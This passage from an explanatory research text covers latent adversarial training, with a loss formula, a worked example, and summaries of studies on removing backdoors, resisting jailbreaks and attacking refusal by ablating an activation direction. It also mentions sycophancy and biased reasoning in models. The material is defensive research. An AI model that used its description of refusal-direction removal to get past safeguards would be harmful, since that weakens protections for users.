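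### Disturbing the internal activations

In ordinary *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to behave well on them. This protects best against failures similar to those they found. *Latent adversarial training* instead looks for harmful disturbances of the model's internal activations, so it doesn't need a prompt that causes the failure. For a prompt x with a desired answer y, the training minimizes:

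L(θ) = maximum over disturbances δ of size at most ε of −log π_θ(y | x, δ)

Here δ is a set of numbers added to the activations at one or more layers, and ε limits its size. Training alternates between finding a δ that makes the desired answer less likely and adjusting the weights to make that answer more likely.

Suppose a model prefers the right answer to a wrong one by 9 to 1, a log-odds gap of 2.2, and that a disturbance of size 1 in the most harmful direction would lower the gap by 3. With ε = 0.5, the worst disturbance lowers it by 1.5, to 0.7, which leaves odds of about 2 to 1. If these are the only two answers, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.40. Training can reduce the loss by widening the original gap or making it less sensitive to the disturbance.

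Casper and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, on image classification, text classification and text generation. Some of their models contained *backdoors*, hidden triggers that cause bad behavior, and the training included no examples of the triggers. They also tested kinds of attack absent from training. Latent adversarial training usually gave better protection than ordinary adversarial training and better performance on clean data. A backdoor trigger is a fairly good stand-in for an unknown feature because the defender doesn't know what it is, but it is artificial because somebody planted it.

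A follow-up on language models, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024), aimed the disturbances at a specific kind of bad behavior. This removed backdoors without knowledge of the trigger and made models more resistant to jailbreaks. The developer must still describe the behavior, which is easy for compliance with harmful requests but harder for a small shift in medical advice.

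Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) report a less encouraging result in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They attacked Llama 2 7B by removing the direction in its activations most closely linked to refusing harmful requests. After latent adversarial training, the model better resisted attacks that used directions from other versions of it, but it was more vulnerable to an attack that used a direction from its own activations. The training seems to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions. A model that resists the disturbances used in training may therefore still be vulnerable to a different kind of internal change.

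None of these three studies measured cue following, so it is unknown whether the disturbances resemble the effects of a user's guess or extra white space. The attention heads that Gupta and colleagues found give some reason for hope, because if many cues act through a few heads, a disturbance that affects those heads could imitate unlisted cues. But the size of a disturbance may predict its effect poorly, since BCT reduced sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B without bringing the model's internal states on clean and cued prompts closer together.

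A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could measure how far each cue in a varied set moves a model's activations, compare that distance with ε, and record the biased reasoning rate for each cue before and after the training. The set should include features that favor no particular answer.

The choice of ε raises the problem of selective resistance again. If ε is too small, the training won't cover the changes that real cues cause, but if it is large enough to cover them, it may also cover changes caused by good evidence. In the example with a gap of 2.2, a model that learned to keep its answer under every disturbance as strong as a misleading guess might also keep a wrong answer when a user supplied a reliable source. Researchers would therefore need to test the trained model with valid corrections as well as with cues.
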